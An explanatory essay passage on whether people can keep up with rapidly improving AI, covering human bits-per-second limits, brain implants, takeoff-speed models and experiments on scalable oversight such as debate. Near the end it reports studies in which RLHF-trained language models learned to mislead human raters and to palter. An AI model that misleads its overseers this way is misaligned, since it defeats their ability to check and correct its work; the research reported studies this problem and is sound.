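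The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, think he has misidentified the slow part. They estimated how much information people handle in a range of tasks, counting only differences that affect the result. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second. Players who memorise a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded take in about 12 bits a second while looking at it, though they hardly need to move. The eyes and other senses collect around a billion bits a second, nearly all of which people never use.

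Zheng and Meister list rates of 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, 39 for speech in 17 languages, and only 13 for listening to English. Much of the disagreement about speech comes from what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known* (2025), a paper comparing human speech with animal communication, gives about 39 bits a second for the sounds and about 13 for the words. All these rates are far below a thousand. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he could just use a telephone.

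The trials so far are consistent with this prediction but haven't really tested it, because the participants have paralysis and the implants are still slower than ordinary speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man whom ALS had left paralysed and barely able to speak intelligibly. Over nearly two years at home, he used a speech implant to communicate almost two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. He rated 92% of the sentences as at least mostly correct.

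Typing implants are slower. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports a top speed of 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6% of words. The participant who reached this speed could still speak, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, and speech is normally several times faster. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which collects the company's own announcements, reports speeds of up to 40 words a minute for people who imagine moving their fingers. The highest speed in a review of implant trials, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, is 78 words a minute, with a vocabulary limited to 1,024 words.

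The table converts these speeds into bits using Zheng and Meister's rate of five characters per word and one bit per character. The conversion is rough and probably overstates the bit rate for the small vocabulary.

| Way of communicating | Words per minute | Bits per second (approx.) | Source for the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable spoken narration | 160 | 13 | Zheng and Meister |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
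| Speech implant, 1,024-word vocabulary | 78 | 6.5 | *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* |
| Speech implant, everyday use at home | 56 | 4.7 | Card and colleagues |
| Neuralink typing, fastest reported | 40 | 3.3 | Tesla Mag |
| Smartphone typing | 36 | 3 | *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* |
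| Typing implant, faster participant | 22 | 1.8 | Brown University |

Cursor control is the one area where an implant may have caught up with able-bodied people. By Neuralink's own figures, an ordinary mouse user manages 8 to 10 bits a second, and one participant exceeded 10 in his first week. The man in the trial by Card and colleagues managed only 2.9. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), Neuralink's next target for speech is 140 words a minute, which would be wonderful for someone who can't speak but is a little slower than reading aloud.

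Another company, Paradromics, reports more than 200 bits a second in *Clinical Study*, a page about its own device. This is how fast the hardware can transfer information, not how fast a person can communicate. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains why the first rate can rise without the second. More electrodes pick up more brain activity, including words a person considers and rejects, or movements they prepare and then cancel. The person still has to choose which of these they mean, and this may take about as long as it does now.

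Keeping up probably depends more on getting information into the brain than on getting it out, and progress on input looks harder. Zheng and Meister point out that after decades of work on implants that stimulate the eye, all the patients who received them remain legally blind. Jiang argues that nobody could simply upload a skill such as playing the piano, because a pattern copied from a pianist's brain would also have to match the recipient's hands, muscles and past experience. He leaves open whether an interface could deliver purely factual knowledge, which is what a researcher would want most.

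Jiang also points out that two people who share a language and a subject can communicate a great deal in a short sentence, since a few words call up what both already know. A rate as low as 10 bits therefore doesn't put a low limit on what somebody can understand, though it does restrict how much unfamiliar material they can absorb in a day and how many decisions they can make. Jiang says it remains an empirical question whether there is a faster stream of thought inside the head that current methods miss.

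The argument that participants would experience a smooth change depends on their abilities rising about as fast as the technology. No trial has yet given anyone a faster way to follow research than reading about it, and implants are still slower than ordinary conversation. Zheng and Meister expect machines eventually to take over settings such as roads and run them at thousands of bits a second. They think people should then stay out of the way, as snails should avoid highways.

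### Improving together with the machines

Most amplification of intelligence so far has happened outside the brain. Sullivan made this point in one of the September 1998 posts, objecting to the idea that "unenhanced" minds had designed faster and faster computers. An engineer uses one chip to design a better one, then uses that to design the next. Computers had also taken over the evaluation of complicated possibilities, he wrote, which left the brain free to come up with ideas. "The next step is obvious," he added, presumably meaning that machines would come up with the ideas too. He saw no reason for the result to be explosive.

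Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) describes a man who combines the two approaches by using his implant to instruct an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer. Neuralink has tried the prototype with one participant and hasn't published its speed or accuracy. Even if the connection were perfect, most of his extra ability would come from the agent, and anyone who can type or speak can already instruct an agent.

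In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), who work at Meta, propose making this kind of partnership the goal of AI research. They want developers to build systems to do research *with* people, from choosing problems and designing experiments to working out why something failed. Each side would improve the other, and people would gain abilities well beyond their present ones, which they call "co-superintelligence". They think this would be faster than building AI that improves itself alone, because today's systems aren't ready for that. They also think it would be safer, because people could steer the work at every step.

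Co-improvement is a sensible proposal for the near future, since people and AI systems are currently good at different things. Over a longer period, however, the gap between the two partners can grow even if both improve every year. Weston and Foerster partly acknowledge this difficulty. They expect AI to outpace us "in more and more dimensions" and successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. Suppose a person and an AI system start out equally capable, and each year the person becomes 10% more capable while the system doubles. After ten years, the person is about two and a half times as capable as before, but the system is nearly 400 times as capable as the person. Weston and Foerster want people to remain a necessary part of every kind of decision. A law or a company rule could require people's involvement, but the research itself might no longer need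 them.

People in this position would depend more and more on the AI system's explanations. Suppose it changes part of its own training and gives a researcher ten pages explaining why. She can come to understand the change by reading about it, just as physicists learned nearly everything they know from other people's explanations. She understands it if she can predict the result of a test that the explanation doesn't mention, or find an error that a colleague has secretly added. But if she would have accepted a false explanation just as readily, she knows only what she was told. Although she has noticed the change and may have the authority to reject it, she has no good basis for deciding whether to. Trials of AI assistance can measure how often this happens.

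Diplomats who follow a negotiation through an interpreter also depend on someone else's account, and they manage quite well. They can catch a bad interpreter, for example by hiring a second one or noticing that the other side's reactions make no sense. The researcher could likewise ask another AI system to check the explanation, although two systems with similar training may make the same mistakes.

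She also needs enough time. If the system makes a hundred changes like this a day, she has a thousand pages to read. At 300 words a page, that takes more than nine hours, even at the top of Zheng and Meister's range for reading and without stopping to check anything. She will probably ask for a summary, and then she has to trust the system to decide what to leave out.

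## How fast a takeoff would be, and how fast people can learn

Whether a researcher would have time to read those pages depends on how quickly the systems improved. In the 1990s Yudkowsky, later a well-known writer on AI risk, illustrated how quick this might be. People had been doubling the speed of computers about every two years. Suppose that computers as able as human researchers take over the work. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so the computers would be infinitely fast after four years.

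Hanson quoted this in one of the September 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues. He called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, but he didn't believe it. In the illustration, the doubling time shrinks in proportion to the computing power devoted to research, and Hanson couldn't tell whether this meant the brainpower of chip researchers or of everybody. Neither version fitted the past. The world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time of computer hardware. The number of chip researchers had grown too, and Hanson didn't expect that employing twice as many the following year would halve the doubling time.

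The economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of components on a chip now took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chip makers had kept up a fairly steady pace only by putting more and more people on the problem.

In his main comment on Vinge, Hanson had explained why this might happen. People usually make the easiest improvements first. Students get better at learning, but teachers cover the most valuable ideas early, so extra schooling eventually adds less and less. Factory workers' speed improves quickly at first and then slowly. For decades, better software had in effect made chip engineers smarter, but chips had also become harder to design, and progress hadn't sped up.

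*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can still speed up even if each improvement takes more work than the last. This happens if the amount of work people can do in a month grows faster than the work each improvement takes. Printing and computer networks helped in the past because they let more people work in parallel and saved them from repeating what others had already done.

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson the same day that he had meant the series as an introduction to positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He didn't find it plausible as a scenario, because nobody could justify assuming that the old doubling time would continue forever or that AI systems would have exactly the abilities of human researchers. He also thought it left out the most important factor, improvement in the quality of thought. He expected much more dramatic change himself. He told the list that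 with computing power equal to a human brain's and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could have a superhuman system running within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

### More's surge

Max More thought that even a real superintelligence would change the world fairly slowly. It would have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would also need money and the cooperation of companies, people and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity seemed to improve, because they first had to reorganise their work. A few very fast minds would therefore make little difference. Millions of them working together would bring impressively swift improvements, but still no sudden break with the past, so he expected a "Surge" rather than a Singularity.

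More's argument is most convincing for products such as medicines and power stations. A new drug has to be tested in people, who get ill and recover no faster than before. The argument is less convincing for AI research, where an experiment is often a program running on the company's own computers. A surge in the wider economy could therefore start with a much faster one inside a few companies. Most of the recent models are about this possibility.

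### When would progress keep accelerating?

More also doubted that human-level AI would quickly lead to anything better. Yudkowsky's reply, *Singularity Analysis* (1998), gave a more careful account than his series. Recursive self-improvement keeps going if each gain in intelligence leads to another at least as large. If the gains get smaller, the AI system gets stuck, perhaps at about the human level. Yudkowsky expected it to get stuck below that level and then quickly surpass us, but he admitted several times that More could be right.

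Economists now use much the same condition in numerical form. In 2025 the research organisation Forethought published two papers about a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve the programs and training methods behind AI while hardware stays the same. In the first, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson made the outcome depend mainly on the returns to research, which they called r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort spent on it doubles.

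Suppose AI systems already do all the research. When their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research per month. But improvements also get harder to find, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. If r is 1, the two effects cancel out and progress stays steady. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The table shows examples in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

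| Returns to research (r) | First four doublings, in months | Time for the whole series |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | No limit |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | No limit |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 41 months |
| Infinite (improvements never get harder) | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 24 months |

The last row is Yudkowsky's series at twice the speed. His illustration works only if improvements never get harder to find, and Hanson was right to object to that assumption. But the figures for chips support Hanson less than they appear to. If chip makers doubled density every two years for about four decades, they achieved some twenty doublings while their research effort doubled a little more than four times. That makes r roughly 5, well above the threshold. Chip research never set off runaway growth by itself, but the researchers were people, and their number doesn't automatically grow when chips improve.

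Nobody knows whether software has returns like that. Eth and Davidson concluded from past progress that r for AI software could well be above 1. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden added two unknowns: how much faster software would improve as soon as AI took over the research, and how far it could improve before reaching a physical or mathematical limit. They ran their model many times with values from the ranges they found plausible, and estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

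These percentages depend heavily on the chosen ranges, but they help in considering whether people could keep up. Three years of progress in one year would give researchers about four months to take in what used to arrive in a year. That would be exhausting, but many of them might manage it. Ten years of progress in one would leave them about five weeks. Both are much slower than Vinge's hard takeoff of less than 100 hours, in which someone who never slept and read 250 words a minute could read at most 1.5 million words, or about fifteen long books.

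### Has it started?

The Forethought papers cover what happens once AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how strong the feedback is already, while people still do much of the work. In their model, AI progress can keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as staff and computing power, if three numbers multiply to more than 1.

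The first is the return to research, which plays the same role as r. They used an estimate that efficiency triples each year, meaning that AI developers need only a third as much computing power as the year before to reach a given level of ability. Staff and computing power for experiments had also roughly tripled each year, so they set the return at 1. The third is how much an improvement in efficiency raises the ability of AI systems. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and got a value of about 6.5. At that value, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index.

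Nobody has properly measured the second number, which is how much more research gets done when AI systems gain one point on the index. Since the other two numbers multiply to 6.5, it has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

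To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff had said in a survey that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. The researchers thought fourfold was very likely an overestimate, so by their calculation progress isn't yet sustaining itself. But they also thought the gain from each additional point had been growing.

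The gap between 9% and 15% isn't very reassuring, because the threshold moves a lot when the inputs change. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that efficiency improves tenfold each year if every part of building a model is counted. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9%. But OpenAI says it now devotes far more computing power to AI that writes code for its own researchers. If research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return is lower and the threshold higher. Two of them described the calibration as "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

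On 28 September 2026, more than twenty researchers published a paper treating this possibility as urgent. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. According to the summary on GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI research, and automating it could add the equivalent of millions more. Hinton and his colleagues think preliminary evidence suggests that this could compress years of progress into months or less. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they also acknowledge that hardware limits, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

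More also expected swift improvements once the workforce reached millions. He and the group disagree more about what that workforce would have to wait for than about its size.

### Waiting for chips and experiments

Testing a new idea for training an AI system usually requires training one, which takes a lot of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of models it released, and the rest for experiments.

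A company with 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments has 100 chips per researcher. If it adds a million AI researchers, it has about one chip for every ten researchers and can still run only as many experiments as before. The AI researchers also need chips to run on. They could choose their experiments more carefully, or learn more from small ones, but one of the main disagreements about the speed of a takeoff is whether that would be enough to make up for the shortage of chips. Two of Cunningham's co-authors, Whitfill and Wu, had tried to settle this by looking at how AI companies changed their mix of staff and chips as prices changed, but the results were inconclusive.

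A shortage of chips could also limit how much a company gains from its ideas. Many improvements in AI training so far have helped large systems much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a system's ability is the smaller of T × A and T × T, where T is the computing power used in training and A is the quality of the methods. If T is 10, raising A from 2 to 10 raises ability from 20 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

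AI might also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two steps of 50 hours each, and AI researchers make the second step ten times as fast. The total falls from 100 hours to 55. Even if they made the second step instantaneous, training would still take 50 hours. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven improvements to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and is then limited by the parts of the work AI can't yet improve. They think the spurts are most likely where results are easy to check.

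Some steps also have to happen one after another, and adding researchers doesn't speed those up much. If the next system can't start learning until the current one has finished a three-month experiment, a million extra researchers won't shorten the wait. The economist Phil Trammell's July 2026 report on this is titled *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites it.

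A successful AI company can ease these shortages by spending its income on more chips, but this kind of feedback is slower because people have to get permission for factories and data centres and then build them. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Delays like these would give people time to catch up, though perhaps less than they would like. While a company waits for a large experiment to finish, its AI systems can keep writing code, analysing old results and proposing new experiments, so the human researchers may have more to read when the experiment ends than when it started.

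### How much people already have to learn

People were finding it harder to reach the frontier of knowledge long before AI did any research. The economist Benjamin Jones called this "the burden of knowledge" in a 2009 paper. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can respond by studying for longer or by specialising, but specialists need larger teams. Jones found in American patent records that inventors were getting their first patents at older ages, specialising more and working in larger teams. He also found, in *Age and Great Invention* (2010), that the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and other great inventors did their famous work rose by about six years during the twentieth century.

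Some knowledge does get easier to learn. Sullivan learned calculus at thirteen, although Newton and Leibniz were in their twenties when they worked it out. Better explanations and notation can save each generation a great deal of effort, and people don't have to learn methods that nobody uses any more. But it took teachers a very long time to make calculus teachable to thirteen-year-olds. If a field changes completely every year, no one will have time to write a good textbook for it.

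In his 1998 comment, Sandberg suggested that the differences between groups of people will keep increasing unless knowledge spreads faster than it grows. Suppose everyone else is always two years behind the leading researchers. If knowledge doubles every two years, the leaders know twice as much as the rest. If it doubles every four months, a two-year delay is six doublings, so the leaders know 64 times as much, even though the rest are learning just as promptly as before.

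Sandberg also saw forces that would keep a leading group from pulling away. People publish their results, sell their technology and teach each other, and new technology had been spreading faster and faster. In the 1980s Swedes called the mobile phone a "yuppie's teddy bear", but by 1998 a good part of the population had one. He also thought a small group would struggle to get far ahead in everything, because it would need specialists in too many fields. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was somewhere between a small nation and the whole world economy. His argument about specialists looks weaker now. If an AI system could do the work of any specialist, one company could run as many copies as it needed in every field, without hiring or teaching outsiders.

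Learning about a technology and making decisions about it take time, and faster research wouldn't necessarily speed up either. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe the pace they have in mind as "a century in a decade". At that rate, an event like the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would last about 31 hours. Kennedy's advisers changed their minds a good deal during those thirteen days. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect laws, regulators and democratic procedures to fall behind during a rapid acceleration, and note that people would have less time to put safeguards in place. They don't estimate how much any individual could understand.

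### An example with readers

A made-up example shows how quickly readers could fall behind. Suppose a research field produces exactly as much as its members can read, and then its output starts to double every T months while the amount they can read stays the same. After t months, they can read a share of 2^(−t/T). If T is 4, they can read half of the output after four months, an eighth after a year and a sixty-fourth after two years.

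If the field doubles its number of readers and they divide the reading without overlap, they can read everything for only one more doubling time, or four months. Good summaries help for longer. If each page of summary replaces ten pages of research, readers gain about 3.3 doublings (2^3.3 is roughly 10), or about 13 months. To keep up for another 13 months, they would need summaries ten times denser, with one page for every hundred pages of research.

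Adding readers every year would help more than adding them once. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the leading AI companies doubled or tripled their staff each year between 2023 and 2025. If the number of readers tripled every year while output grew eightfold, the share they could read would still fall to three eighths after one year and about 5% after three. The companies would also have to teach the new people, and would soon run out of people to hire.

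This assumes that the doubling time stays at four months. If it halves with every doubling, as in Yudkowsky's series, the doublings take 4, 2, 1, ½ months and so on, and all of them fit into eight months. Summaries ten times denser then let readers keep up for about seven months instead of 13. Making them ten times denser again adds only about three weeks, and a third tenfold improvement adds about two days. No real field could follow that curve for long, but if one followed it even for a while, each improvement in reading would help for less time than the last.

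The four months in the example is only a convenient number. Researchers have measured doubling times for the length of task that AI systems can complete, but these aren't the same as doubling times for the amount people would have to read. An AI system might do longer tasks and write less about them, or produce a thousand useless drafts for each good result.

### Does anyone need to read it all?

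A good objection to the example is that most research output doesn't need a reader, as the useless drafts suggest. Doctors keep up with medicine fairly well while reading only a tiny part of what medical journals publish, because other people review the trials and write guidelines for them. A company testing a million small changes to a program may need to know only about the three that worked. Keeping up depends on how fast the number of important results grows. If that number grew only as the square root of total output, it would double every eight months instead of every four, and after a year the readers could still follow about a third of the important results.

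But somebody has to decide which results are important. People in a field now usually do this for each other, and they know enough to disagree about it. If an AI system did it, they would have to trust its choices as well as its summaries. Dawn Song of Meta, one of the people behind the September 2026 paper, told the *Wall Street Journal* that people already need AI to monitor the work of AI agents because human ability alone isn't enough (Jeong 2026, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*).

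Another difficulty in the paper, according to the Israeli report *'מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים'* from Srugim, is that as fewer people take part in AI research, it will become harder to understand how decisions are made in it and what the systems can really do. This could happen even if the amount to read stayed the same. Researchers learn a lot when their own work goes wrong, such as when an experiment fails for an unexpected reason. Someone who only reads the results may never find out how close they came to being different.

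InfoCom reports that Hinton and his colleagues propose, among other things, placing independent auditors inside AI companies and limiting how fast the ability of AI systems may increase. Such a limit would help readers more reliably than better summaries would. If it lengthened the doubling time in the example from 4 months to 12, readers could still read half of everything after a year. The limit would work only if somebody could measure ability accurately and the companies, and perhaps their foreign competitors, obeyed it.

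In 1998 Finney imagined a "social shear", in which laboratories would produce ideas much faster than society could use them. Some people would rush ahead, others would hang back, and others would try to hold society together. Hanson replied that there had always been far more ideas than anyone could put into practice, and that the speed at which people could absorb changes had long been one of the limits on economic growth.

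If this continued, people would need to keep up only with the ideas that somebody used, and these would arrive at a pace people could more easily follow. That is reasonable to expect for most of the economy, for the reasons More gave, but less so for AI research, because the feedback that Cunningham and colleagues describe doesn't have to pass through the rest of the economy. A company can use a better training method in its next model before any customer or regulator has heard of it, and its researchers may have only until the next training run starts to decide whether they understand it.

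## Experiments on whether people can judge and learn from AI work

A researcher who has to approve a change before the next training run starts may have less relevant expertise than the AI system whose work she is judging. Experimenters can study a milder version of this problem by choosing questions whose answers they already know, giving AI advice to people who don't know the answers, and counting how often those people end up right.

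### Judging a better-informed adviser

In 2018 the AI researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called *debate* to help people in this position. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so that a non-expert judge could often reach the truth.

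*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a successful early test, in which two AI systems read a story and argued about it in front of people who couldn't see it. These people gave the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. But they could have become about as well informed as the debaters just by reading the story, while people judging a superintelligence would lack much more than a document.

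Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. Half the judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical. Experts had checked the claims against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The judges gave an answer, spent three rounds questioning either two AI debaters or a single AI consultant, and then answered again. The consultant argued for the right answer half the time.

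Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft and "mirror life" (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Their debater, Claude Opus 4.5, was much stronger than the GPT-4o that Rahman and colleagues had used. They recruited 507 people for five versions of the experiment and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the general topic.

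| Study | Kind of help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Two debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One consultant | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two debaters, several judges voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped in both studies and a single consultant didn't, but guessing alone would have produced just over half of the largest gain for individual judges. They had two answers to choose from, so guessing would have raised their accuracy from 41% to 50%, compared with the 57.6% they reached. The people with a consultant didn't start below 50%, so they couldn't have improved by guessing. With roughly a hundred people in each version, 57.6% is also hard to distinguish from guessing. Carro and colleagues wrote the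 statements themselves and didn't have experts check them.

Combining judges worked better. The last row of the table shows the result of pooling the verdicts of small groups, with more weight given to confident judges. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate added nothing. Confidence was also useful more generally. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts that people gave with at least 85 out of 100 confidence, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%. But only 28% of the verdicts met that standard, so an overseer who relied on them would have to leave most questions undecided.

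In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges who heard from a single consultant were more likely to accept true advice than false advice, but they still often accepted false advice. When the judge started out wrong and the consultant was right, the judge switched to the right answer in 75% of sessions. When the judge started out right and the consultant was wrong, the judge gave up the right answer in 51%.

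Talking to a consultant also left the judges too sure of themselves. Rahman and colleagues scored confidence by squaring the difference between a judge's stated confidence and the result (1 if the judge was right, 0 if wrong), so lower scores are better. The judges averaged 0.231 after a debate. After talking to a consultant they averaged 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by claiming 50% confidence every time.

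AI systems could judge instead of people, and they are often more accurate. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time after a debate. But debate doesn't reliably help AI judges. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

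### Critiques, displays and persuasive training

Pointing out possible mistakes is a simpler kind of help than a debate. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an early experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could also read an AI system's criticisms.

People may also be better at criticising answers than at producing them, which would fit the difference between finding a solution and checking one. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people did worse than AI systems at answering exam questions. But when they reviewed a small AI system's answers to mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 46% for the system. When they reviewed its critiques of answers, they were right 56% of the time, about nine points more often than the critiques were. Reviewers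 would have fewer errors to correct with a much stronger system, since this one was wrong more than half the time.

Other aids have made people faster or more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants checked records of what an AI agent had done. With the usual step-by-step display, they missed small errors that had large effects. They found errors faster and felt surer of their decisions with a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

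*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers 122 questions on which an AI system had low confidence in its answer. Showing people the system's top two candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the system had answered correctly without their help. On questions it had answered incorrectly, the gain was only 5 points, too small to rule out chance.

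A further problem is that AI companies train their systems on people's judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people rate a system's answers and the company adjusts the system to get higher ratings. If the raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, the training rewards both. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), giving people three to ten minutes to check each answer. The training didn't make the systems better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 for computer programs.

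In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the same kind of training raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. It also produced more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. These results concern ratings and wording, so they are better evidence of what the training encourages than of how often people are fooled.

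All these experiments test whether a person's verdict is worth acting on, which is a small part of participating in events. They don't require the person to understand much. A judge in a debate about mirror life can pick the right side because one debater caught the other in a contradiction, and still know very little about the subject.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess is a good subject for studying whether people can learn more from an AI than its verdict, because programs have been stronger than the best players for decades. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game from only the rules by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in the program that human players didn't have and teach them to four grandmasters, all current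 or former holders of world championship titles.

They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected, and searched its internal calculations for patterns that distinguished the two. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept, and kept it only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both tests.

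Each grandmaster tried to solve 12 or 16 positions, then saw AlphaZero's solutions without any explanation in words, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. Together they chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions (25%) before seeing the solutions and 24 of 51 (47%) afterward. If full mastery means always choosing AlphaZero's move, they closed about 29% of the gap between their initial score and full mastery by studying roughly a dozen examples each.

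One position shows the kind of idea they had to learn. A grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further, let Black chase it away with a pawn, and retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, so the detour was useful even though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, White would have been lost. An ordinary club player can follow this explanation, although one of the best players in the world didn't find the idea.

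The result gives some support to Hanson's view that a mind able to think abstractly can learn concepts from a stronger one. It also tests foresight a little, since the grandmasters had to predict AlphaZero's moves in positions they had never seen. But the results were uneven. One grandmaster's score rose from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another's only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. The grandmasters' scores improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the players might simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unusual moves unrelated to the concepts would have helped settle this.

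The grandmasters studied only material that researchers had picked out as teachable. During a takeoff, somebody would have to do that work again for each new system. Many of the rejected candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so we can't conclude that people could learn just 2% of what AlphaZero knows.

### How far Go players caught up

Go players have had several years to learn from superhuman programs. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and by early 2017 players could use a similar program for free. Shin, Kim and colleagues examined millions of professional moves in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). After such programs appeared, players made better decisions and tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves tended to be good.

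*Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on elite players, describes another study, by Choi and colleagues, that shows when professionals improved. The quality of their decisions was fairly stable until the free program came out. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the program, didn't improve significantly, which is good evidence that the program caused the change.

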